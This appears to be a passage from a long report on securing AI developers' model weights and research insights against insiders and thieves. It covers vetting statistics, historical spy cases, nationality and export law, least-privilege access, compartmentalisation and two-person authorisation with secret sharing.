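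Passing either test is evidence that an employee is not a spy, though weaker evidence than one might hope. The chance that an employee is a spy is one in 1,000 before testing. Among those who pass, it falls to about one in 4,200 with the strict test and about one in 1,200 with the lenient one. The strict test therefore cuts the risk from each remaining employee to roughly a quarter of what it was, but only if the company is willing to lose 16 per cent of its innocent staff.

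Real vetting partly addresses this problem because it uses several checks and treats a warning sign as a reason to look further. Suppose the company gives everyone two tests, each with the strict threshold's error rates, and acts only when both raise an alarm. If the errors are independent, it would flag 6.4 spies on average and about 256 innocent people, so one in 41 of those flagged would be a spy. The improvement depends on that independence, but an intelligence service that gives its agent a good false history may defeat the questionnaire, the interview and the call to a referee together, because all three test the same story.

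The base rate also makes a low number of flagged staff hard to interpret. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists a low number as evidence that insiders lack the motive to cause harm, provided that the vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. That condition is essential, because the lenient test in the Council's example flags only 41 people out of 10,000 and misses most of the spies. A developer that reports few flags should therefore also say what its screeners look for and, ideally, how often they catch a planted test case.

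Vetting can still be worthwhile for a developer. In the earlier example of 2,000 people who could copy the weights, vetting that cut each person's risk to a quarter of its original level would lower the chance of at least one failure over five years from 86 to 39 per cent. That reduction is optimistic, because vetting does little to prevent mistakes such as clicking on a fake login page. Cutting the number of people with access from 2,000 to 100, without vetting, would lower the five-year risk to about 10 per cent.

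### Spies who held clearances

Several of the most damaging American spies had passed every check the government required of them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 before the FBI arrested him in 1994. In a review that year, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the CIA for tolerating his drinking and careless handling of secrets, and for being slow to look into his finances, though he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary.

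Checks before hiring did not catch Ana Montes, who was already working for Cuban intelligence when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She became one of its leading analysts on Cuba, passed a polygraph in 1994 and kept spying until her arrest in 2001. She spied out of political sympathy rather than for money, so there were no unexplained purchases for an investigator to find.

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow at intervals between 1979 and 2001 while working for the FBI. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2003 and concluded that he escaped detection more because of long-standing weaknesses in the FBI's internal security than because of his own skill. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test. It also spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, which shows how much harm a false suspicion can do even when the investigators are professionals with wide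 legal powers.

In a more recent leak, Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group. The Air Force inspector general's 2023 review found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some had failed to report it properly. His easy access to material unrelated to his job did more damage than the clearance itself.

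These cases do not prove that vetting is useless. Katherine Herbig, in a 2017 study for the US Defense Department, counted 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, a period when millions of people held clearances. The count leaves out everyone who escaped detection, and nobody knows how many more people would have committed these offences without vetting. But the known cases show that a clearance is weak evidence about any particular person, even when a government has used all its legal powers to vet them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the insider risk and that foreign agents are especially difficult to catch.

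### Foreign nationals

The sharpest dispute over vetting concerns staff from other countries, on whom AI research in the United States depends. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

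The main security reason for treating these researchers differently is that a state can pressure them by threatening relatives who live under its control, even if they don't want to help it. In a case outside AI research, a Brooklyn jury in 2023 convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a former official to return from New Jersey. Prosecutors said the campaigners had brought his elderly father from China to put pressure on him. China's intelligence law also obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Someone with no family abroad and no foreign citizenship is less exposed to such pressure.

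Nationality is nevertheless a very poor test for spies. In the previous section's example, a company has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. Even if eight of the ten spies were foreign nationals, along with 40 per cent of the innocent staff, excluding all foreign nationals would remove 3,996 innocent people to get rid of eight spies. The strict polygraph would find as many spies while flagging fewer than half as many innocent people. Foreign services would also adapt by recruiting citizens, as Moscow did with Ames and Hanssen.

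Many excluded researchers would go to a competitor, and Just Security names China as the main alternative destination for this talent. Investigations can drive people away even when they don't lead to exclusion. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecuted people for economic espionage and academics for undisclosed links with China. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply, and those who think about leaving may not leave, but losing even a small fraction of its best researchers would harm a developer.

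American law forbids much selection of employees by nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by national origin, which covers ancestry as well as birthplace. A 1986 immigration law also bans discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. Both laws have exceptions for certain national-security or other legal requirements. A company's voluntary vetting scheme does not seem to qualify by itself, so a developer that rejected applicants merely for being born in China would take a serious legal risk.

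Export law, by contrast, can require employers to consider nationality. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The company may need a separate licence for each person. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, and some employers get this wrong. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum and had wrongly claimed that export law forbade hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

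On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Just Security reports that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and also cut off access for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, for those two models only.

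Just Security recommends that developers look at conduct and contacts instead of nationality. American arms-export rules already provide a precedent. They let defence companies make some transfers after screening an employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing ties with their nationals or government agents, and business or financial interests there. Under the proposal, most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous biological and cyber abilities would go through the fuller review, and the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

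This is fairer than a ban and probably more accurate, but a test of contacts can still become a test of origin. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, which screeners could count against her. To avoid that, they would need to ask who could put pressure on her, how, and what she would do about it. The SenL duty to report foreign contacts could help, provided that an employee can report a threat to a relative without losing her job. Otherwise, the people under pressure have the strongest reason to say nothing.

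Vetting employees does not remove legal restrictions on what they may see. Just Security notes that US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to receive military technical data, and that a model might generate such data during a weapons-related test. A developer may therefore have to keep Chinese nationals out of certain tests. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* also include what screening standard would be equivalent for non-US citizens and for offices abroad.

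### Proposals for government help

The government holds records that developers lack, so most proposals for stronger vetting involve it. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, a period that ended in early October. These partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum does not require that help. Nevo also makes personnel security one of the main parts of his proposed national programme.

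*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible projects using the views of 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society. Seven more experts judged how difficult each project would be. Government-supported vetting and monitoring of staff with access to sensitive AI systems came tenth for cost-effectiveness, which combines importance, effort and how much others are already doing. It did not reach the top ten for importance alone, where a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first and protecting models with confidential computing came fourth. With so few people scoring, the exact positions mean little, but the list suggests that these experts consider such vetting useful but would not put background checks at the centre of a developer's defences.

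Just Security suggests that the government keep the counterintelligence file and give the company only a recommendation about access. That way, no one would have to show a suspected spy the evidence, and agencies could use classified sources without disclosing them. Congress could also override the California disclosure rules only for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

If a vetting recommendation were secret, neither the company nor the employee could check the reasoning behind it, even though most people flagged by vetting are innocent. An applicant who fails a federal clearance may have a right to appeal, depending on the agency. An AI researcher who lost access to the models because of a secret recommendation would need something similar, such as a hearing before a reviewer who is cleared to read the file.

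## Least privilege and need to know

In the example of 2,000 people who could copy a model's weights, cutting their number to 100 lowered the risk more than vetting all 2,000 did. A company can make such cuts by applying two principles. Least privilege limits what a person or program can do, so an engineer who restarts failed training runs is allowed to restart them but not to copy their checkpoints. Need to know limits what a person learns, so the same engineer would not receive the design notes for the next model.

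A company can apply either principle and neglect the other. A researcher with read-only access to every design document cannot change or delete anything, but she can learn all of the company's methods. A storage administrator may be able to copy encrypted files without being able to read them, and could still pass the copies to somebody who has the key. Least privilege matters more for model weights, because a thief can run a model without understanding it, while need to know matters more for algorithmic insights, which a person can take just by reading or hearing them.

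Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Need to know is an older rule of military secrecy. Rose and colleagues include least privilege in their definition of zero trust and apply it to what people can see as well as what they can open, so a researcher who does not need a database should not find it listed.

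### How the system decides a request

In NIST's model, one component decides whether to allow a request and a different one opens the connection. Rose and colleagues divide the work between three parts:

1. The policy engine compares the request with the company's rules and decides whether to allow it.
2. The policy administrator carries out the decision by telling the enforcement point to open or close the connection.
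3. The policy enforcement point stands between the requester and the resource. It opens the connection, watches it and ends it when the permission lapses. In practice it often has two halves, a program on the laptop and a gateway in front of the resource.

These parts exchange instructions over their own channel, separate from the traffic that carries people's work, so a researcher who can reach a gateway still cannot send it instructions. The division also lets a company run hundreds of simple gateways, one beside each sensitive system, while keeping the rules in one place where an auditor can read them.

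The decision depends on the circumstances named in NIST's fourth tenet, such as the state of the device and the time of day. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft of its practice guide, also lists the requester's role, the sensitivity of the resource and the user's location, and Rose and colleagues include reports of attacks in progress. At an AI developer, the main signals might work like this:

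- To prove her identity, a researcher touches a hardware security key, a small device that signs a fresh challenge from the login server. The signature covers the website's address, so a signature made for a fake login page is useless at the real one.
- Management software on her laptop reports whether the company issued the machine, whether its disk is encrypted and whether it has the latest security updates.
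- A staff directory shows her role, meaning her team and her current projects.
- She states her purpose, usually by citing an open entry in the company's task-tracking system.
- The engine notes the time of the request and sets a time for the permission to end.

Access rules based only on roles are coarse. A role-based rule might admit everyone on the team that fine-tunes models, whereas an attribute-based rule might admit a member of that team only for her own project, on a healthy company laptop, at an approved location. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider role-based rules enough against opportunistic hackers, but call for attribute-based rules when a company wants to stop criminal groups and its own insiders.

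A company can apply the signals as a checklist, in which every item must pass, or add them up into a score. With a score, a familiar location can make up for an out-of-date laptop. That may be acceptable for the staff directory, but a checklist is safer for model weights, because an attacker could earn most of the points in a score from signals that are easy to fake.

Both methods leave some doubt about who is asking. Rose and colleagues accept that a company can reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it.

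### A researcher asks to fine-tune a checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a checkpoint, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. The simplest arrangement is standing access, which lets her account read the checkpoint folder at any time for as long as she works at the company. She copies the file to her own workspace and starts training.

Under least privilege, she asks for the right to run a job and never gets the file:

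1. She signs in with her security key and asks the training service to fine-tune a particular checkpoint on a particular dataset, for a stated project, within eight hours.
2. The gateway in front of the service holds the request and refers it to the policy engine.
3. The engine confirms that she belongs to the project, that the project covers this checkpoint, that her laptop is healthy and that the task is still open. It may ask her to touch the key again.
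4. The policy administrator issues a credential that works only for this job and expires after eight hours. It then tells the gateway to let the job through.
5. The training service loads the weights from a central store under its own account. Her account cannot read them at any point.
6. The service puts the new checkpoint back in the store. She receives graphs of the training, test scores and permission to put questions to the new model.
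7. The credential expires when the job ends. If her laptop fails a check halfway through, the gateway can close the session early.

| Situation | Standing access to the file | Right to submit a job |
|---|---|---|
| She has no fine-tuning to do this month | She can still copy the weights | She can do nothing with the checkpoint |
| An intruder takes over her laptop | The intruder can copy the weights | The intruder can submit jobs in her name but cannot read the file |
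| Someone bribes her | She can hand over the weights | She can misuse or tamper with the model but cannot hand over the file |
| She moves to another team | She keeps access until somebody removes it | She loses access when the project list changes |
| The training service has a security flaw | She gains nothing new | She may be able to reach the weights through the flaw |

The expiry time can matter a great deal even when people have to open the file itself. Suppose 200 researchers each need a checkpoint for 40 hours a year. With standing access, all 200 accounts can open it at any moment. If access lasts only for the hours of need, the average number that can open it at any moment is 200 × 40 / 8,760, or about 0.9. A thief who broke into one of those accounts at a random moment would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of finding that it could open the checkpoint.

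An intruder who controls a researcher's laptop can get around expiring access by waiting until she next asks for access, or by asking in her name. Expiring access therefore works best when each new request needs a fresh touch of her security key and a purpose the company can verify, or approval by a second person.

Expiry also removes permissions that people no longer use. Staff keep their old access when they change projects, because engineers complain about permissions only when they lack one. Microsoft, which sells tools for managing permissions, reported in its *State of Cloud Permissions Risks* (2023) that accounts in the cloud systems it examined used only about 1 per cent of the permissions they held. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would give administrators only short-lived rights for a specific task, which the system removes automatically and records for later review.

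Emergencies are a weak point in all such schemes. If the policy engine fails at night during a training run that costs millions of dollars, the engineers on duty need another way in. Companies commonly keep an emergency account, and an attacker who finds its password bypasses every check. Companies still need the account, but they can lock the password in a safe and set off an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

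### Service accounts and narrow interfaces

In the example, the researcher cannot read the weights, but the training service can, using a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program. Developers have many such accounts for jobs such as copying checkpoints, running nightly tests and loading models onto the servers that handle customer requests. No person uses these accounts day to day, so nobody is likely to notice odd behaviour. Their passwords also often stay in configuration files for years.

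These passwords leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a figure from RAND's 2024 report that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on the hosting site GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a password or access key. The usual remedy is to give programs no permanent passwords. When each job starts, the cluster issues it a credential that covers only the files it needs and expires when the job finishes.

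A service with broad permissions can also let people do things they aren't permitted to do themselves. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. For example, if the training service uses its own account to run any code that researchers submit, a researcher without permission to read the weights can submit code that reads them and prints them to a log file.

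The service therefore has to restrict what a job can do. It might let researchers choose the data and settings for a training program that the company maintains, and return only scores and graphs. This works well for routine fine-tuning but much less well for studying a model's inner workings, because researchers doing this have to examine the weights or the calculations the weights produce, and often write new code to do it. For this work, the company has to either allow more freedom inside an isolated network or accept that a few people will have direct access.

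Even a narrow interface that never releases the model file can leak a small part of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent ordinary queries to two older OpenAI models and worked out the complete final layer of each for under $20. That layer is a tiny part of a model, and the method did not recover the rest. Still, the experiment shows why a company should also limit and monitor queries.

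### How far developers had gone

The urgent recommendations in RAND's 2024 report include centralising all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, authorising fewer people to read them, and hardening the interfaces through which everyone else uses the model. The report found that leading developers had not yet fully implemented its priorities, although most were feasible within about a year.

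Central storage makes the other two measures practical, because a company cannot control access to copies it has lost track of. At SL2 and above, RAND expects developers to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that this rule eliminates whole categories of attack on employees' devices.

A year later, Google's AI laboratory described a similar approach. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that training a large model involves many teams, which leaves many people with access to the weights. They propose giving access only to individuals who need it, and only for as long as they need it. The rule covers buildings and computing clusters as well as software. Staff would need several proofs of identity, such as a security key. A dedicated team would continuously review who has access and how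 each person uses it, looking for permissions to remove and for suspicious behaviour.

Shah and colleagues also want fewer people to be able to access the weights on their own. They recognise that researchers would then need interfaces good enough for their normal work. Other programs that use the model would connect through a narrow interface with its own defences against copying, and the company would search for weights stored in the wrong place.

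This is a good design, but it is weak evidence of what happens in practice. Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory, and much of their security discussion is about what a developer should do. They don't say how many people had access to Google's weights before or after any reduction.

There is also little evidence from after 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers have probably adopted the more basic measures for protecting insights, but they did not audit any company. Their view is plausible, since most of those measures are standard at large technology companies, but it is little help in judging whether developers have adopted the stricter controls that would stop an insider.

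### Protecting knowledge as well as files

A researcher who never touches the weights may still know why the model is good. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study of this problem on 20 July 2026. They identify 44 attack vectors against algorithmic insights, of which 38 come from the 2024 report on weights. The six new ones are:

- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
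- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- drawing an insight out of an employee in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights

Most of these attacks don't involve a file that a company could lock. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human intelligence the most serious category, and worried especially about employees accidentally revealing information at conferences and social events. They also thought amateurs could exploit several of the 44 vectors, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

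The study draws on a May 2025 workshop with 20 specialists, half of whom attended in person, and eight follow-up interviews. Most of the specialists had security backgrounds, and only one had expertise in AI research. Their judgements about how secrets leak therefore deserve more weight than their judgements about how restrictions would affect research.

The team derived five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, from this material. They are matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The central measure is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information into compartments that each have their own list of authorised people.

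Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional company. Its training team has found a recipe that needs far less computing power than competitors use to reach the same ability. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. In a company with no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop.

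| Level | Main limit on sharing | What Dr Chen gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Secure logins and encrypted, logged messages, but no compartments | She opens the training team's files and reads the full recipe |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, named members and technical enforcement | An authorised colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques; the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between these compartments |
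| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people approve the summary; her copy carries a hidden marker, and software restricts any document she bases on it |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings and separate staff | She does not know who works on the recipe; administrators relay her question, and the answer arrives on a removable drive at a handover point |

The levels also affect daily life at the company. At ISL3, the company bans personal devices and most USB drives for research, requires clear desks and screens new recruits. At ISL4, there is no Wi-Fi where people handle insights, remote work is possible only from approved fixed locations, and guards may search bags at the exit. Staff in powerful roles must take holidays, so that a stand-in has a chance to notice misuse. At ISL5, the company ends remote work on insights, restricts travel and may require some people to live on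 or beside the site.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that a developer could reach ISL3 and still be recognisable as an ordinary company. Reaching ISL4 or ISL5 would change how it operates and take years of preparation, and it might require government help.

A simple calculation shows what compartments can achieve and how easily a company can undo the benefit. Suppose that the insights sit in *n* compartments of equal value and each employee belongs to *k* of them, chosen at random. If an attacker compromises *m* employees, the expected share of insights exposed is

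1 − (1 − *k*/*n*)^*m*.

If there are ten compartments and each employee belongs to one, a single spy exposes 10 per cent of the insights, and five spies expose 41 per cent on average. If each employee belongs to three, the figures rise to 30 and 83 per cent. A real attacker would also look for an executive or an infrastructure engineer who belongs to all ten. This is why ISL5 forbids anyone in the most sensitive compartments to belong to a second one. That rule is particularly hard to follow in AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from several areas.

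### The dispute over compartments

The experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, most experts on both sides accepted that security was needed and that strong security would have significant drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the protection justified those drawbacks for a given company.

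The paperwork is probably the smaller drawback. Suppose that 300 researchers each put a question to another compartment twice a month, and that each answer takes two hours to write and approve. The answers would take 14,400 hours a year, about the work of eight full-time employees. The larger drawback is that researchers can't ask about work they don't know exists. Dr Chen could ask about the recipe because she knew that it existed. A researcher in a sealed compartment may spend months on an approach that another team has already tried and abandoned, without either team finding out.

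The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the classic example of both restricting information and sharing it. General Leslie Groves, its director, wanted each person to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer nevertheless held regular meetings at the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists discussed work from across the project. The physicist Richard Feynman ran a group of young technicians there who did calculations by machine without knowing what they were for. He later recalled that the group solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on. The group had also found a way to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose may explain only part of the gain.

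Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments would have kept some material from him, but he worked on the bomb's central mechanism and needed to know much of what he gave away. An AI developer's compartments likewise cannot protect a project from a disloyal researcher who works on it.

Whether compartments are worthwhile depends on numbers that no one has measured. Suppose that they slow a company's research by 5 per cent, so that it loses 0.6 months of progress a year. Without them, suppose the company has a 20 per cent chance each year of a theft that gives a rival six months of progress, and that compartments would prevent half of such thefts. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.6 months a year, which equals the progress lost to slower research. A company that fears a determined state would estimate a higher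 chance of theft, while one that expects rivals to discover its methods within weeks anyway would estimate a smaller loss from each theft.

This calculation includes only the company's own lead. If a thief used the methods to build a dangerous system, other people would suffer much of the harm, whereas stronger compartments would slow only the developer's research. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to choose weaker compartments than the public would want.

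Restricting only a few important insights would avoid many of the drawbacks of broader restrictions, but choosing those insights is difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak in a phone call. Researchers may also fail to recognise an important idea until many colleagues have heard it. Still, a company usually knows which training recipe it is using for its next model, and could restrict that recipe without restricting everything else.

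### OpenAI's shared code repository

In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation into internal openness at OpenAI, based largely on accounts from five people familiar with the company's practices. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo). The sources said anyone with access to the code could also see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. They said the company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, a workplace chat service.

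OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or the model weights. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said the company has restricted access to sensitive research material.

The two accounts are compatible, because a company can guard its most important files strictly and still let thousands of employees read enough ordinary code to infer a good deal about its methods. The five sources are anonymous, and some may describe conditions that have since changed. OpenAI has reason to present its controls favourably.

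Shared repositories are common and useful because engineers can see how another team solved a problem, reuse its code and correct a fault everywhere at once. Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg, in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016), reported that all full-time Google engineers could see more than 99 per cent of the files, with tighter limits on some critical algorithms. Google had by then spent years building BeyondCorp, so a company can check each request strictly and still let its engineers read almost everything.

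The sources described OpenAI's repository as dense and complicated. Its size and complexity may have deterred some intruders in the past, but AI agents can now search through that much code. In July, according to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Broad internal access makes an ordinary account theft like this more damaging.

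Search tools for employees raise the same problem. A court filing alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The Indian Express also reports that he looked for officials who were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. A tool that can read all of a company's documents needs to check which ones the user is allowed to see before it answers, or it becomes another confused deputy.

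Chat services have exposed several developers. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. The company said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to all staff, which implies that every employee could see those details. In late October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included some business contact information and basic account records, which neither confirms nor rules out the claim about model details.

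Some employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to the five sources. Several came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept an open research culture because it attracts staff and helps new ideas emerge.

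OpenAI's priorities may now be shifting. In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one source. OpenAI says it now reviews the security of its internal tools regularly, and it has announced another round of internal security work. The Indian Express does not report how many employees can open OpenAI's separate, restricted repositories, so outsiders cannot tell whether the secrets in them are available to a few dozen people or to most of its researchers.

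## Two-person authorisation

Anyone who can open a company's model weights alone can also take them alone, however few people have that access. Two-person authorisation removes that power by requiring approval from two authorised people for each sensitive action. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue that the draft SL5 standard builds on, includes it as control AC-3(2), "dual authorization". The organisation lists its most sensitive commands, and its systems carry out a listed command only after both approvals.

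Unlike two-person authorisation, separation of duties (control AC-5 in the same catalogue) divides a process between people with different jobs, each of whom acts alone. In NIST's example, staff who manage access permissions should not also manage the audit logs. Under this rule, an administrator can still give a friend access to the weights without asking anyone, but cannot erase the record.

Reviewing actions after the fact protects weights even less. A company can log every privileged command and have somebody check the log for misuse. This works well for a suspicious payment that a bank can reverse, but by the time a reviewer notices an unexplained copy of the weights, the thief already has it.

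### Approval software and two people in a room

For operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues would let a company enforce the two-person rule through either approval software or a cryptographic key that no single person holds. They would require at least one approver to be a SenL-5 custodian, the most thoroughly vetted grade of staff. They consider the rule particularly important because private vetting is so limited.

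Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working example of approval software. An employee who needs the weights proves their identity with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. In its announcement, Anthropic presented this as established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

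The protections Anthropic announced in May 2025 did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Those are the people who use the approval system. Anthropic claimed only that the second approval makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

Approval software has to tie each approval to one exact action. If an approver approves "access to the checkpoint store for debugging", the requester can copy everything in the store. A safer system shows the approver the file, the operation and the destination, and cancels the approval if the requester changes any of them.

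Some actions, such as pulling a drive out of a server, never pass through approval software. For these, a company can require two people to be in the room. Thiergart and colleagues would require this at all times in Red Zones, the hardened areas where staff may store or process protected information. Anyone who is not SenL-5 staff, including SenL-4 staff and visiting technicians, would need a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company would log everything the escorted person did. To be useful, the second person has to understand the work well enough to tell a routine repair from a theft.

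### Splitting a key between people

A company can encrypt the weights and divide the key so that no administrator can switch off the two-person rule alone. Cutting the key in half is a poor way to divide it, because someone who holds half of a 128-bit key has only 2^64 possibilities left to try, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a much better method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on two points determining a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

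1. The computer picks a random whole number from 0 to 16, in this case 5, as the slope of the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0.
2. It calculates f(1) = 16 for Alice, f(2) = 21, which leaves 4, for Bob, and f(3) = 26, which leaves 9, for Carol.
3. It gives each custodian their share and erases the secret and the slope.

To recover the secret, Alice and Bob subtract her share from his to get the slope, 4 − 16 = −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from Alice's point gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. Bob and Carol get the same answer. Their slope is 9 − 4 = 5, and going back two steps from Bob's point gives 4 − 2 × 5 = −6, which equals 11 modulo 17.

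Alice learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. Her share of 16 could come from a secret of 0 and a slope of 16, or from a secret of 3 and a slope of 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the computer was equally likely to pick any slope, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. The computer has to allow a slope of 0, because otherwise Alice could rule out 16 as the secret. A real system uses a prime larger than any possible key, so there are too many possibilities to guess the key. To require three people instead of two, the system uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

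The number of shares is a compromise between the risk of theft and the risk of loss. Suppose each custodian independently has a 1 per cent chance of losing their share and a 1 per cent chance of letting a thief copy it. If there are two shares and both are needed, the thief has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting the key, but the company has a 2 per cent chance of losing it. If there are three shares and any two are enough, both risks are about 0.03 per cent.

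Shamir's scheme protects a key only while it is split into shares. The computer that creates the shares and the computer that recombines them both hold the whole key, so anyone who controls either can steal it. Threshold cryptography reduces this risk by letting each custodian's device do part of a decryption or signature without ever assembling the key. The company also has to change the key when custodians leave, because otherwise two former employees could combine their old shares.

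### How much a second approval helps

Let *n* be the number of people who can approve access, and let *p* be the chance that a thief gains control of any given one, through bribery, threats or a stolen account. If these events are independent, the chance that the thief controls at least one approver is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

and the chance that the thief controls at least two is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

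The extra term removes the cases in which the thief has exactly one. With an illustrative *p* of 1 per cent, the results are:

| Number of approvers | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Requiring two approvals from a pool of 50 people is barely safer than requiring one from a pool of 10. A company that adopts a two-person rule but makes every senior engineer an approver to avoid delays loses most of the benefit. The large reduction in risk comes from requiring two approvals and keeping the pool of approvers small.

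Two-person authorisation can take little staff time if researchers usually submit jobs and rarely open the weights themselves. Twenty requests a week across the company, each taking an approver ten minutes, would use about 170 hours a year.

### When the two approvers are not independent

The 0.4 per cent figure assumes that the thief has to overcome each approver separately. This is reasonable for ordinary dishonesty. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* states that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than misconduct by one. An employee who tries to recruit a colleague also risks being reported to the security team.

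Collusion is easiest when the requester can choose the approver. NIST suggests rotating authorisation duties. If software instead picks the approver at random from the other nine people in a pool of ten, a corrupt employee with one accomplice in the pool has a one-in-nine chance of getting the accomplice. The employee could withdraw the request and try again, so repeated withdrawals should set off an alarm.

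An attacker may also control both accounts without collusion. In February 2016 thieves ordered about $951 million in transfers from Bangladesh's central bank, and $81 million of it disappeared through the Philippines. SWIFT, the network that carried the orders, warned its members that the attackers in such cases had obtained valid credentials from staff authorised to create payment messages and staff authorised to approve them. Two logins give little protection if an intruder can steal both from the same compromised network.

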